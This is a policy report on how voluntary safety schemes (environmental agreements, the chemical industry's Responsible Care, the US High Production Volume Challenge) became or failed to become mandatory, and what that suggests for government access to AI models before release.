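# How voluntary regulatory regimes become mandatory, and what that suggests for access to AI models before release

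## Voluntary rules, binding rules and the steps between them

A government that wants a firm to test a product, report an accident or show a new design to an inspector can require it by law, or ask and let the firm decide. Many safety duties that now carry legal penalties began as practices that some firms adopted by choice, often under a scheme drawn up by their industry or a ministry, before a legislature required them of every firm. Other voluntary schemes ran for decades and never became law.

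In this report, a voluntary regime is a scheme of testing, reporting or review that a firm may decline or leave without legal penalty. A mandatory regime requires the same acts by law, and a firm that refuses can be punished or lose the right to sell its product. Conversion is the change from a voluntary regime to a mandatory one covering largely the same acts. The acts must largely match because legislatures also pass many laws on subjects that no voluntary scheme ever covered, and those laws are little evidence of how voluntary schemes end.

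As of December 2026, governments in the United States and the United Kingdom still rely mainly on developers' consent to test the most capable AI models before release. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Congress was not close to doing so. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the day of the signing that the talks had broken down, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* (Belmore, 2026) reported that one senator's attempt failed two days later.

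### From a pledge to a statute

The steps from voluntary to binding rules, in rough order of increasing state involvement, are company pledges; agreements with government; government programmes; conditions of funding, publication or purchase; orders under existing powers; and new statutes. The first three steps come from research on environmental policy. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, sorted Europe's schemes by the degree of public intervention and found pledges, negotiated agreements and public programmes in wide use.

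Firms that make a pledge set their own targets and decide whether and how anyone will check them. Most of the industry pledges that Börkey and Lévêque examined had no numerical target and no provision for monitoring or sanctions. The best-known AI example dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as product safety and security; the number of signatories later reached 15. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company is free to rewrite its pledge in the meantime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the AI laboratories' pledges on this ground, and adds that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow.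 It also credits the laboratories with building testing programmes that go beyond what the law required.

Officials and firms negotiate the terms of an agreement together, but whether it binds anyone depends on the country. German constitutional law kept the federal government from signing such agreements with industry, so ministers acknowledged them informally, for instance at a press conference. Dutch officials signed a separate contract with each participating firm, and a civil court could enforce it against the firm. The Dutch arrangement is a borderline case under the definition given above, because a firm was free not to sign but was bound once it did. In AI, the main American agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google,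 Microsoft and xAI as new partners in May 2026, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, whose partnerships dated from 2024 and had since been renegotiated.

In a government programme, a public body writes a standard that qualifying firms can choose to adopt. The European Union has run one for environmental management since 1993. A firm reviews its own sites, submits the results for outside verification and may then display a statement that it takes part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a comparable voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced AI models can break into computer systems.

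Pressure on firms rises when someone makes a voluntary step a condition of getting something they want. A funder can require registration before it pays for a trial, a journal can refuse to publish results from an unregistered trial, and a government department can decline to buy from a supplier that skipped a test. Denmark attached a similar condition to its carbon dioxide tax in the 1990s. Energy-intensive companies could get part of the tax back if they paid for an independent energy audit and made every investment it identified that would recover its cost within four years for heavy industry, or six years for other companies. Companies could legally stay out of the scheme, but they paid the full tax. If a company joined and then broke the agreement, it owed the full tax and had to repay what it had saved. By 1996 only 19 firms had signed, but they accounted for a fifth of Danish industrial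 energy use.

The next step after such conditions is an order under existing powers, which makes a voluntary regime mandatory. The executive uses an existing law to require what it had previously requested. The Biden administration did this with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, covered the start of the resulting duty on AI developers to report their safety test results to the government. An order can be issued quickly and withdrawn just as quickly, and a later executive order revoked the policy on which this duty rested.

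A new statute takes longer to pass and is harder to undo. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one that imposes some duties on AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Policy can move down these steps as well as up. American AI policy went from pledges in 2023 to compulsory reports in 2024, and then back to agreements and a voluntary accord in 2026. The accord is hard to classify. The president signed it alongside the companies, which makes it look like an agreement, and called it "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats it as industry self-regulation with a formal stamp. The early steps can still be useful if a law comes later. *Voluntary agreements between government and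 business* (Bryden et al., 2013), a review of 47 studies, found that governments may use what they learn from a voluntary agreement to develop later legislation.

*Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, gives several commercial reasons why firms take on costs that the law does not impose, among them lower energy bills, easier recruitment and customers who will pay more for a cleaner product. It also describes "regulatory gains", which come from avoiding a law. A firm may hope for the same target with more freedom in how to reach it, which can leave the public no worse off, or for a lower target, which harms the public. German industry's 1990s agreement on greenhouse gases was criticised for setting too low a target. In return for it, the federal government dropped two planned ordinances, one on waste heat and one on energy audits. The agreement implied an average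 improvement in energy efficiency of 1.2 per cent a year, less than the 1.8 per cent a year that industry had achieved without it from 1970 to 1993. Regulatory gains depend on the background threat, which is firms' expectation that legislation will follow if they do not volunteer enough.

### Reporting, test data and review before sale

Voluntary schemes call for quite different actions from firms, and the differences are clearest once a law makes those actions compulsory. Three duties recur: reporting an event after it happens, producing test data about a product, and submitting the product for review before sale.

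Reporting after an event places little burden on the firm but depends heavily on honesty. Civil aviation is the usual model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points to its mandatory reporting of safety occurrences and the exchange of that information between companies and authorities. Such reporting is hard to compel because often only the people involved know that a near miss took place. A penalty for failing to report does little if no one else can detect the omission, and people have a reason to keep quiet if they can be punished for what they report. So a law that compels reports usually also has to protect the people who make them.

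Producing test data is expensive, and firms have to pay for it before anyone knows whether there is a hazard to find. That encourages free riders, firms that benefit from their industry's voluntary scheme without sharing its cost. If nine of a chemical's ten manufacturers pay to test it, the tenth benefits from a clean result for free. A law can address this directly by specifying who must test, for what and by when. Its drafters must also decide how small a firm or product has to be before testing is no longer worth the expense. Even with the data, a government may lack the power to act on a worrying result.

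Review before sale puts much of the burden on the government, which needs enough skilled staff to examine the product while the firm waits. Under a voluntary scheme, a slow or underfunded reviewer is an irritation because the firm can go ahead anyway, but under a mandatory scheme that reviewer holds up the whole industry. The law must also settle what happens when the reviewer objects. The duty amounts to consultation if the firm only has to submit the product and listen, but to licensing if the firm needs approval before it can sell.

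Pre-deployment access, under which a government or outside evaluator tests an AI model before its release, mostly resembles review before sale, because an outsider receives the product itself before customers do. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the CAISI agreements of May 2026 cover evaluation both before and after public release, and that developers may supply versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see its underlying capabilities. The agreements provide only for consultation, since CAISI does not issue a licence that it could withhold. They also partly resemble the duty to produce test data, because the evaluations create new knowledge about hazards. However, government staff do much of the testing, whereas a chemical company would normally run or commission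 its own.

The histories of medicines and genetically modified foods therefore deserve the most weight as precedents for access to AI models, followed by the history of chemical testing. Aviation reporting is a better guide to the incident-reporting duties that the three American states have already enacted. Those duties also show that one industry can be at the statute step for one duty and at the agreement step for another. Even the closest precedents are only loosely comparable. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* observes that fast-changing capabilities make an audit before release "a moving target", and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint (the outcome a drug trial is designed to measure) or an airworthiness standard.

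### Triggers, thresholds, sunset clauses and hammer clauses

Four drafting terms recur whenever a legislature converts a scheme or prepares to.

A trigger is the event, missed target or date that starts a conversion, whether or not anyone wrote it down beforehand. European environmental agreements commonly put the trigger in writing. The government promised not to introduce new legislation unless industry missed the agreed target.

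A threshold is the size, volume, severity or capability above which a duty applies. In 1984, for example, Congress amended the American hazardous waste law to extend shipping paperwork requirements to businesses producing more than 100 kilograms of such waste a month.

A sunset clause ends a rule, a scheme or a ban on regulating at a set date unless someone renews it. The 1984 amendments created an ombudsman's office for complaints about the waste programme, and the U.S. Code's *Hazardous Waste Management* (2013) provides that the office "shall cease to exist 4 years after November 8, 1984". A sunset clause can also make a ban on regulating temporary, as in a draft bill of June 2026 that would bar certain state AI laws for three years, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

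A hammer clause is a strict rule, written into the law, that takes effect automatically if the regulator or the industry misses a deadline. For example, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency until 31 March 1986 to write standards for smaller waste producers. If the agency was late, requirements set by Congress would apply to those producers.

### Reading the historical cases

People tend to remember the voluntary schemes that became mandatory and forget the rest. A drug law has a date and usually a tragedy attached to it, while a weak code that stays voluntary for thirty years leaves little to write about. Anyone who studies only the famous laws will conclude that voluntary schemes normally become binding, and that whatever those laws have in common is the cause. Geddes, a political scientist, described this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990).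 Geddes took three well-regarded studies that had picked their cases by outcome, and found that the conclusions of all three changed when their arguments were retested on cases chosen without regard to outcome.

Many voluntary schemes have been forgotten. A 1996 European Commission survey counted more than 300 negotiated environmental agreements in the EU, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. The count was incomplete and covered only one kind of scheme in one field of policy. A fair account therefore has to include schemes that stayed voluntary, such as the American consultations on genetically modified foods, and attempts at conversion that stalled. Even then, a few well-documented cases cannot show how often voluntary schemes become law. They are more useful for showing how a conversion happened or what prevented it.

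The other trap is assuming that a harm caused the law that followed it. Many safety laws follow a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem to the top of the political agenda, and sometimes that harm did produce the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after a disaster, and cites the poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, after which approval before sale became compulsory. But the same passage notes that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some compulsory certification, because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Aeroplanes crashed often in the early 1920s, so a historian could easily attribute that law to a recent accident and overlook the industry leaders' support for it.

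A bill may also have been in committee for years before the accident that seems to explain it, in which case the accident affected the law's timing more than its content. It helps to ask whether similar accidents, earlier or in other countries, led to no law, and whether the new law would have prevented the accident. Making a voluntary regime mandatory is also not always an improvement. Bryden et al. found little evidence on whether voluntary agreements work better or worse than compulsion, and some of the most effective agreements in their review already penalised firms that stayed out or failed to comply.

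## Checking whether a threat of law stands behind a voluntary scheme

Even if no one is considering a law, a firm will probably keep up a voluntary practice that pays for itself. A practice that costs more than it saves is less secure, because it often depends on the threat of a law. Before relying on such a practice, officials need to know how likely a law is, what it would cost firms and whether firms believe it is coming.

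### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli developed the standard model of this bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a cut, and both sides estimate how likely that is. An agreement can save money because the firm chooses its own methods and the government avoids some administrative costs.

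If a firm refuses to volunteer, its expected cost is the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the probability that the law passes. The firm will accept voluntary costs up to roughly that amount. For example, if a law would cost a firm $10 million and the firm thinks it has a 0.4 probability of passing, the firm will spend up to about $4 million voluntarily. If an accident raises the probability to 0.8, the limit rises to about $8 million, even though the proposed law is the same.

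The firm may be able to spend less than its limit. Suppose flexible methods let it achieve the law's full pollution cut for $8 million instead of $10 million, and smaller cuts cost proportionately less. If the law has a 0.4 probability of passing, a regulator who walks away from the talks will get, on average, 40 per cent of that cut. A voluntary scheme delivering the same 40 per cent would cost the firm $3.2 million, while its limit of $4 million would pay for 50 per cent of the law's cut. Any deal in that range suits both sides, and where they settle depends on their bargaining power. At a probability of 0.8, the range runs from 80 per cent of the law's cut to all of it.

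Segerson and Miceli reached the same conclusions in general form. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and a more probable law generally means a larger cut. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can, but won't necessarily, reach the level of abatement that is best for society. The bargain also depends on how probable each side thinks the law is. If the regulator in the example puts the probability at 0.4 and the firm puts it at 0.3, the firm will spend no more than $3 million, the regulator will insist on a cut that costs $3.2 million, and the talks will fail.

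Free riding makes agreement harder when a law would apply to a whole industry. Suppose ten identical firms each face an expected cost of $4 million from a proposed law, and the government will drop the proposal if the industry spends $18 million in total. Five firms could cover that for $3.6 million each, less than the law's expected cost, but four would have to pay $4.5 million each, which is more. So if five firms take part, none of them can leave without ending the scheme, and the other five pay nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry under threat of an emissions tax and likewise found that a sub-group of firms has reason to take part despite the free riders. The paying firms also have a reason to support making the scheme mandatory, since a law that split the same $18 million among all ten firms would halve what each of them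 pays.

Firms differ in how hard they resist. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines what the regulator gets from every firm. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) tested the threat of a tax in laboratory experiments and found that the outcome depended critically on how severe the tax was and whether participants could talk to each other.

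### Volunteering just enough to prevent a law

Firms can often make a law less likely by acting early, though the calculation so far treats its probability as outside their control. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money. If a firm voluntarily cuts some pollution, the law's supporters have less to gain from a campaign, and if it cuts enough, they will not start one.

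Suppose a law limiting a plant's pollution would be worth $6 million to nearby residents, and getting it passed would cost them $2 million. If the owner does nothing, they campaign for the law and end up $4 million better off. If the owner volunteers pollution cuts worth slightly more than $4 million to them, the law would add less than $2 million in benefits, which is less than the campaign would cost. Pre-empting the law in this way leaves the residents slightly better off than a campaign would have, and the owner avoids stricter limits.

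The result is worse when campaigning is very expensive. If a campaign would cost the residents $5 million, the owner can prevent it with cuts worth little more than $1 million to them. Legislators who acted without waiting for a campaign would have given the residents the full $6 million benefit. The public can also lose if no outsider checks what the firm is doing, because residents may overestimate the firm's efforts and drop a campaign that would have been worth the cost. Officials may also settle for too little. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that schemes offering firms publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

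Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on American releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases as this measure rose, which fits the theory. But conservation groups can also embarrass companies and influence their customers, so the result does not separate the effect of these pressures from fear of a new law.

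### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care. It made the programme a condition of membership, but one of its board members described its approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but no code specified how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to verify.

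King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their sector's norm were more likely to be members of the scheme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

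That last difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this method could use only the minority of firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement. Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction and still have improved more slowly than its competitors outside the scheme.

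Firms that choose to join may also differ from the rest in ways that affect their pollution. To address this, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect emissions at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gave the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might lead the whole company to join but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size, found no average reduction and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations, so the size of the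 harm is uncertain.

The main point in the programme's favour is its effect on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a figure of 0.66. An explosion hurts the company responsible far more directly than routine emissions, which may explain why members took safety more seriously than pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, also found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. A trade association could reasonably count that as success even if pollution had not improved.

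The industry accepted part of the criticism. Terry Yosie, the vice-president for Responsible Care, said in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need clear, impartial checks and either pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

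Outside certification alone seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the scheme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without checking whether its targets are demanding.

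The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2 per cent rise, alongside which the council noted a 14 per cent increase in the number of facilities reporting such pollutants. Neither figure compares members with non-members, so neither can show whether the programme caused the change.

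### Seven programmes compared

Responsible Care is only one scheme, and an unusually lenient one. For their book *Reality Check* (2007), the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer assembled case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The table draws on their summary, Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*

| Programme | Pressure or reward | Estimated effect |
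|---|---|---|
| 33/50, US toxic releases | Publicity; some firms also feared regulation | Up to 28 per cent, though one study found that participation increased emissions |
| Keidanren plan, Japanese industry | Possible tax or emissions trading | On course for its target; an economic slowdown makes the plan's own effect unclear |
| UK climate change agreements | Part of a package with an energy tax | Modest |
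| Danish energy agreements | Near-total tax rebate, repayable if a firm broke its agreement | 2 to 8 per cent |
| German industry declaration, cement | None at first; government pressure later | No faster than the earlier trend |
| Climate Wise, US greenhouse gases | Technical help | Little or none; no detectable effect after two years |
| California household energy schemes | Advice from utilities | Several per cent in at least two of three schemes |

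None of the energy programmes achieved a reduction as large as 10 per cent, and about 5 per cent was typical. Programmes with stronger incentives achieved slightly more per participant, but the clearest difference was in enrolment, which was almost universal in some of them. This qualifies the bargaining model's prediction that a stronger threat produces a larger cut. A threat or a tax rebate may do more to bring firms into a scheme than to increase what each firm does once it has joined. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that deep reductions in pollution require mandatory programmes.

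Weak targets are probably part of the explanation. Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine earlier studies and also found disappointing performance. Darnall suggested in Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) that some companies outside the programmes may have set themselves stronger goals than the programmes required.

The 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut releases of 17 priority chemicals, had the largest estimated effect, but its results are hard to interpret. Some of the reductions came from binding rules, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the Environmental Protection Agency had promised that firms that stayed out would receive no special scrutiny. Some firms still joined because they expected regulation, so firms may not believe an official statement that there is no threat.

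### Signs that a threat is credible

Ministers can easily threaten a law, and firms know this. An existing legal power is better evidence of a credible threat, because the government can act without passing a new law. American nuclear operators, for example, run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards and assesses plants, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the power to close them. The institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox noted that the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition than the chemical industry, so the commission may not fully explain the institute's success. A legal power is a weaker threat if using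 it takes years, a problem that limited the American chemical testing programme.

A drafted rule makes a threat more credible because firms can estimate its cost and officials can adopt it quickly. The threat works only while the government is prepared to adopt the rule. German ministers lost that leverage when they gave up their two planned ordinances in exchange for industry's greenhouse gas agreement. A deadline matters because officials can otherwise keep giving a failing scheme more time. The European Commission set a deadline for carmakers' voluntary emissions target and said it would propose a law if they missed the target.

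If officials lack the power to act, the threat of law depends on whether the legislature can pass one. Segerson (2013), in *When Is Reliance on Voluntary Approaches in Agriculture Likely to Be Effective?*, concluded that voluntary schemes for farmers need market demand, substantial public money or the political will to regulate if the schemes fail. A deadlocked legislature removes the last of these, and firms can then be expected to do little beyond what pays for itself. The breakdown of the Senate's AI talks in September 2026 made a federal statute less likely, but three states had already legislated, so AI developers could not dismiss the risk of binding rules.

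## Measuring what a voluntary scheme leaves out: chemical testing in the United States

The threat of a law may bring firms into a voluntary scheme, but officials still have to check what those firms deliver. Six things are worth measuring: the share of targets that firms take on, which firms stay out, how many withdraw, how late the work is, how good it is, and whether the scheme covers newcomers. The High Production Volume Challenge asked American companies to publish basic safety data on about 2,800 chemicals. It shows how to measure all six, because both the government and an outside critic kept detailed counts.

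### What companies agreed to do

In 1997 the advocacy group Environmental Defense looked for public safety data on a sample of 100 heavily used industrial chemicals and found large gaps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then checked all the chemicals in that category and found that only 7 per cent had a full set of basic data and 43 per cent had none. The chemical industry's main trade association, which also ran Responsible Care, reached similar conclusions in its own study. The three organisations designed the Challenge together and launched it in October 1998.

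The Challenge covered chemicals whose production and imports across all companies totaled at least a million pounds a year, according to 1990 figures. A company that sponsored a chemical promised to publish data on six subjects: short-term toxicity, repeated exposure, reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to aquatic life, and the chemical's fate in the environment. These data could show which chemicals needed closer study, but they were too limited for a full risk assessment.

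EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) sets out the program's steps. A company sent a letter naming its chemicals and the year in which it would start work on each. That year, it submitted summaries of existing studies and a test plan for filling the gaps. EPA posted these online, and anyone could comment for 120 days before testing began. The company then carried out any tests and submitted its final data. Companies were supposed to finish by the end of 2004, and EPA to publish everything by the end of 2005.

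Companies that made the same chemical could form a consortium and share the cost. They could also sponsor a chemical through a parallel international programme, which gave the public less access to work in progress. EPA said it would consider a test rule, a regulation that requires manufacturers to do the testing, for any chemical that no one sponsored.

### The share of chemicals with a sponsor

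Companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals by July 2004, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. Of these, 1,859 were on the original list of 2,782, so sponsors had taken on 67 per cent of the listed chemicals. The other 363 were not on the list, and many were included only because they belonged to the same chemical family as a listed chemical. Counting them would overstate coverage at 80 per cent.

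That lower figure understates participation, because many listed chemicals no longer needed a sponsor. In *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge*, Denison (2004), a scientist at Environmental Defense, tried to identify those that still did, using counts from a few months earlier. EPA had exempted 154 chemicals, and governments were handling another 180. Companies had sponsored 1,916 of the remaining 2,448, leaving 532 without a sponsor.

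Denison then checked newer production figures and wrote to 202 companies that had reported making or importing the unsponsored chemicals. Production of 266 had probably fallen below the threshold, and seven seemed about to gain a sponsor. Another 156 were probably true orphans, which companies still produced in high volumes but no one had sponsored. The status of the last 103 was unclear, so there were between 156 and 259 true orphans.

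The coverage rate is the number of sponsored chemicals divided by the number that should have had a sponsor. With 156 orphans, the rate is 1,916 out of 2,072, or 92 per cent, and with 259 it is 88 per cent. Denison thought the industry as a whole deserved credit for this.

However, the list reflected production in 1990, and coverage of a fixed list can look high while a growing share of the market falls outside it. By 2002, production of another 735 chemicals had passed a million pounds a year, and companies had sponsored only 112 of them. Including these chemicals, companies had sponsored 2,028 out of 2,807 to 2,910, or 70 to 72 per cent.

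In 2005 the industry announced an extension to cover newly eligible chemicals. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007) found that companies had sponsored 231 of the 574 chemicals eligible for the extension, and that none of the resulting data was public yet. The table uses these 2007 counts. "Final data" means that the sponsor considered its data complete or that the international programme had approved a final report.

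| Chemicals counted | With a sponsor | With final data |
|---|---|---|
| Original list, after exemptions and removals: 2,164 | 1,899 (88 per cent) | 959 (44 per cent) |
| Original list plus eligible newcomers: 2,738 | 2,130 (78 per cent) | 959 (35 per cent) |

The scheme's coverage was therefore 88 per cent if measured by promises for chemicals on the original list, or 35 per cent if measured by finished work on chemicals in high-volume production.

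### Who stayed out and who left

The orphans were concentrated among companies that made products from coal and coke ovens, many of which stayed out of the Challenge. Koppers Industries had 13 and United States Steel had 10, the two highest counts, and neither company answered Denison's letter. Some coal and coke-oven products are among the largest industrial chemicals by volume, so a count of chemicals understates how much material the Challenge missed.

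Some of the biggest participants also left chemicals unsponsored. EPA's list of sponsors shows 149 chemicals for BASF and 124 for Dow, but Denison found that each company also produced eight orphans. A count of participating companies would not have shown this. Because one sponsor covered a chemical for every company that made it, the others could free ride. Outsiders could not always identify these free riders, because some companies had claimed their link to a chemical as confidential business information. Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004) urged EPA to challenge those claims.

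Officials can easily miss withdrawals if they track only the total number of orphan chemicals. Between late 2006 and July 2007, sponsors withdrew from two chemicals and new sponsors took on two others, so the total stayed the same.

Companies also moved commitments from the American programme to the international one. The total number of sponsored chemicals changed little between 2000 and 2004. In 2000 every commitment was in the American programme, but by July 2004, 851 chemicals, or 38 per cent, were only in the international one. EPA was concerned about the loss of public access but had not tracked individual moves. Work in the international programme was also slower. By 2007 sponsors had made a first submission for 97 per cent of chemicals in the American programme and 52 per cent in the international one.

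### Late and weak submissions

In July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, sponsors had made final submissions for only 51 per cent of the chemicals they had taken on. They had made no submission at all for 20 per cent. Denison gave the industry a B+ for sponsorship and an F for final submissions.

EPA's record-keeping had made earlier delays harder to see. If a test plan arrived late, the agency changed the chemical's start year to the year the plan arrived. Sponsors could also ask for a later start year, until EPA stopped allowing this in 2004. In July 2004, 105 chemicals in the American programme still had no test plan, but EPA counted only 47 as overdue, partly because it left out those due later in the year. Keeping the original date alongside any revised one would have kept the delays visible. The agency also fell behind in its own work, and by July 2007 it had not commented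 on any of the last 31 submissions whose comment period had closed.

The quality of the submissions is harder to measure than their lateness. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the required data points. They planned to fill 50 to 60 per cent with existing studies and the rest with estimates from computer models or from data on similar chemicals. EPA had encouraged this because it saved money and laboratory animals, but estimates based on similar chemicals work only if the chemicals are similar enough. EPA and Environmental Defense reviewed the submissions separately, and for 83 per cent of them at least one reviewer thought more testing was or might be necessary.

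Environmental Defense also graded each test plan it reviewed, and the average grade fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. These were an advocacy group's grades for first submissions, many of which sponsors later revised, so they are weak evidence about the final data. EPA's early checks of final submissions are better evidence. The agency found remaining gaps in at least two of the first five it assessed, and it had no power to make the sponsors fill them.

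### Needing data to demand data

Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave EPA the power to require tests. To use it, the agency had to show either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and it reached people or the environment on a significant scale. In both cases, the agency had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

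Showing a possible risk is difficult when no one has tested the chemical, so EPA relied on production and exposure for the orphans. It already had production figures, but manufacturers held much of the exposure information. To get the facts it needed to write further regulations, EPA issued separate reporting rules in August 2006 that required manufacturers of 243 orphans to hand over exposure information and unpublished studies. It later withdrew 35 chemicals from those rules.

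Each test rule also needed a public comment period, an economic analysis and approval from the White House budget office. In the law's first 30 years, EPA obtained compulsory testing for only about 200 chemicals, about 60 of them through agreements with industry.

EPA completed three test rules for the orphan chemicals, all titled *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals*. It issued the first in 2006 and the other two, subtitled *Second Group of Chemicals* and *Third Group of Chemicals*, in 2011.

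| Proposed | Final | Chemicals proposed | Chemicals in final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | March 2006 | 37 | 17 |
| July 2008 | January 2011 | 19 | 19 |
| February 2010 | October 2011 | 29 | 15 |

The 2006 rule covered fewer chemicals than EPA had proposed, partly because the threat of compulsory testing led some companies to sponsor chemicals voluntarily. They could still do so after the proposal, as long as they submitted full studies and met the proposed deadlines. EPA removed other chemicals because their production had fallen. The final rule covered 17 chemicals, and EPA later dropped one.

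EPA dropped 13 of the 29 chemicals in the third group. While it was working on the rule, new information showed that 12 no longer met the test for production, exposure or release. Adequate data already existed for the thirteenth, and EPA postponed a decision on one more chemical. Six of the 13 it dropped came from coal, so part of the industry that had largely ignored the voluntary scheme also avoided some of the compulsory testing.

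EPA proposed a test rule for 23 of the last 45 orphans. It could not show enough exposure to require tests for the other 22, so it proposed requiring their manufacturers to notify the agency before changing production or use in a way that could increase exposure. Denison and Tracy supported this combination in *No orphan left behind*.

### The case for the Challenge

The Challenge produced far more data than compulsory testing had. Sponsors delivered 959 final data sets in less than nine years, or about 110 a year, while EPA had obtained compulsory testing for about seven chemicals a year. By June 2004 sponsors had also reported 11,601 existing studies, 59 per cent of which had not been public before the Challenge. Denison, one of its sharpest critics, agreed that it was producing basic information on more chemicals in much less time than any earlier effort.

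The gap in output arises partly because a test rule leads to new tests, while most of the Challenge's data came from old studies or estimates. The gap also reflects how weak section 4 was, so it does not show that a voluntary scheme would outperform a law like the European Union's REACH, which requires companies to supply data if they want to sell a chemical.

Publishing data also did not become the normal practice EPA had hoped for. EPA examined 286 chemicals that first reached high-volume production in 2002 and found no public data on any of the six subjects for 58 per cent of them. The figure for the original list had been 43 per cent before the Challenge began.

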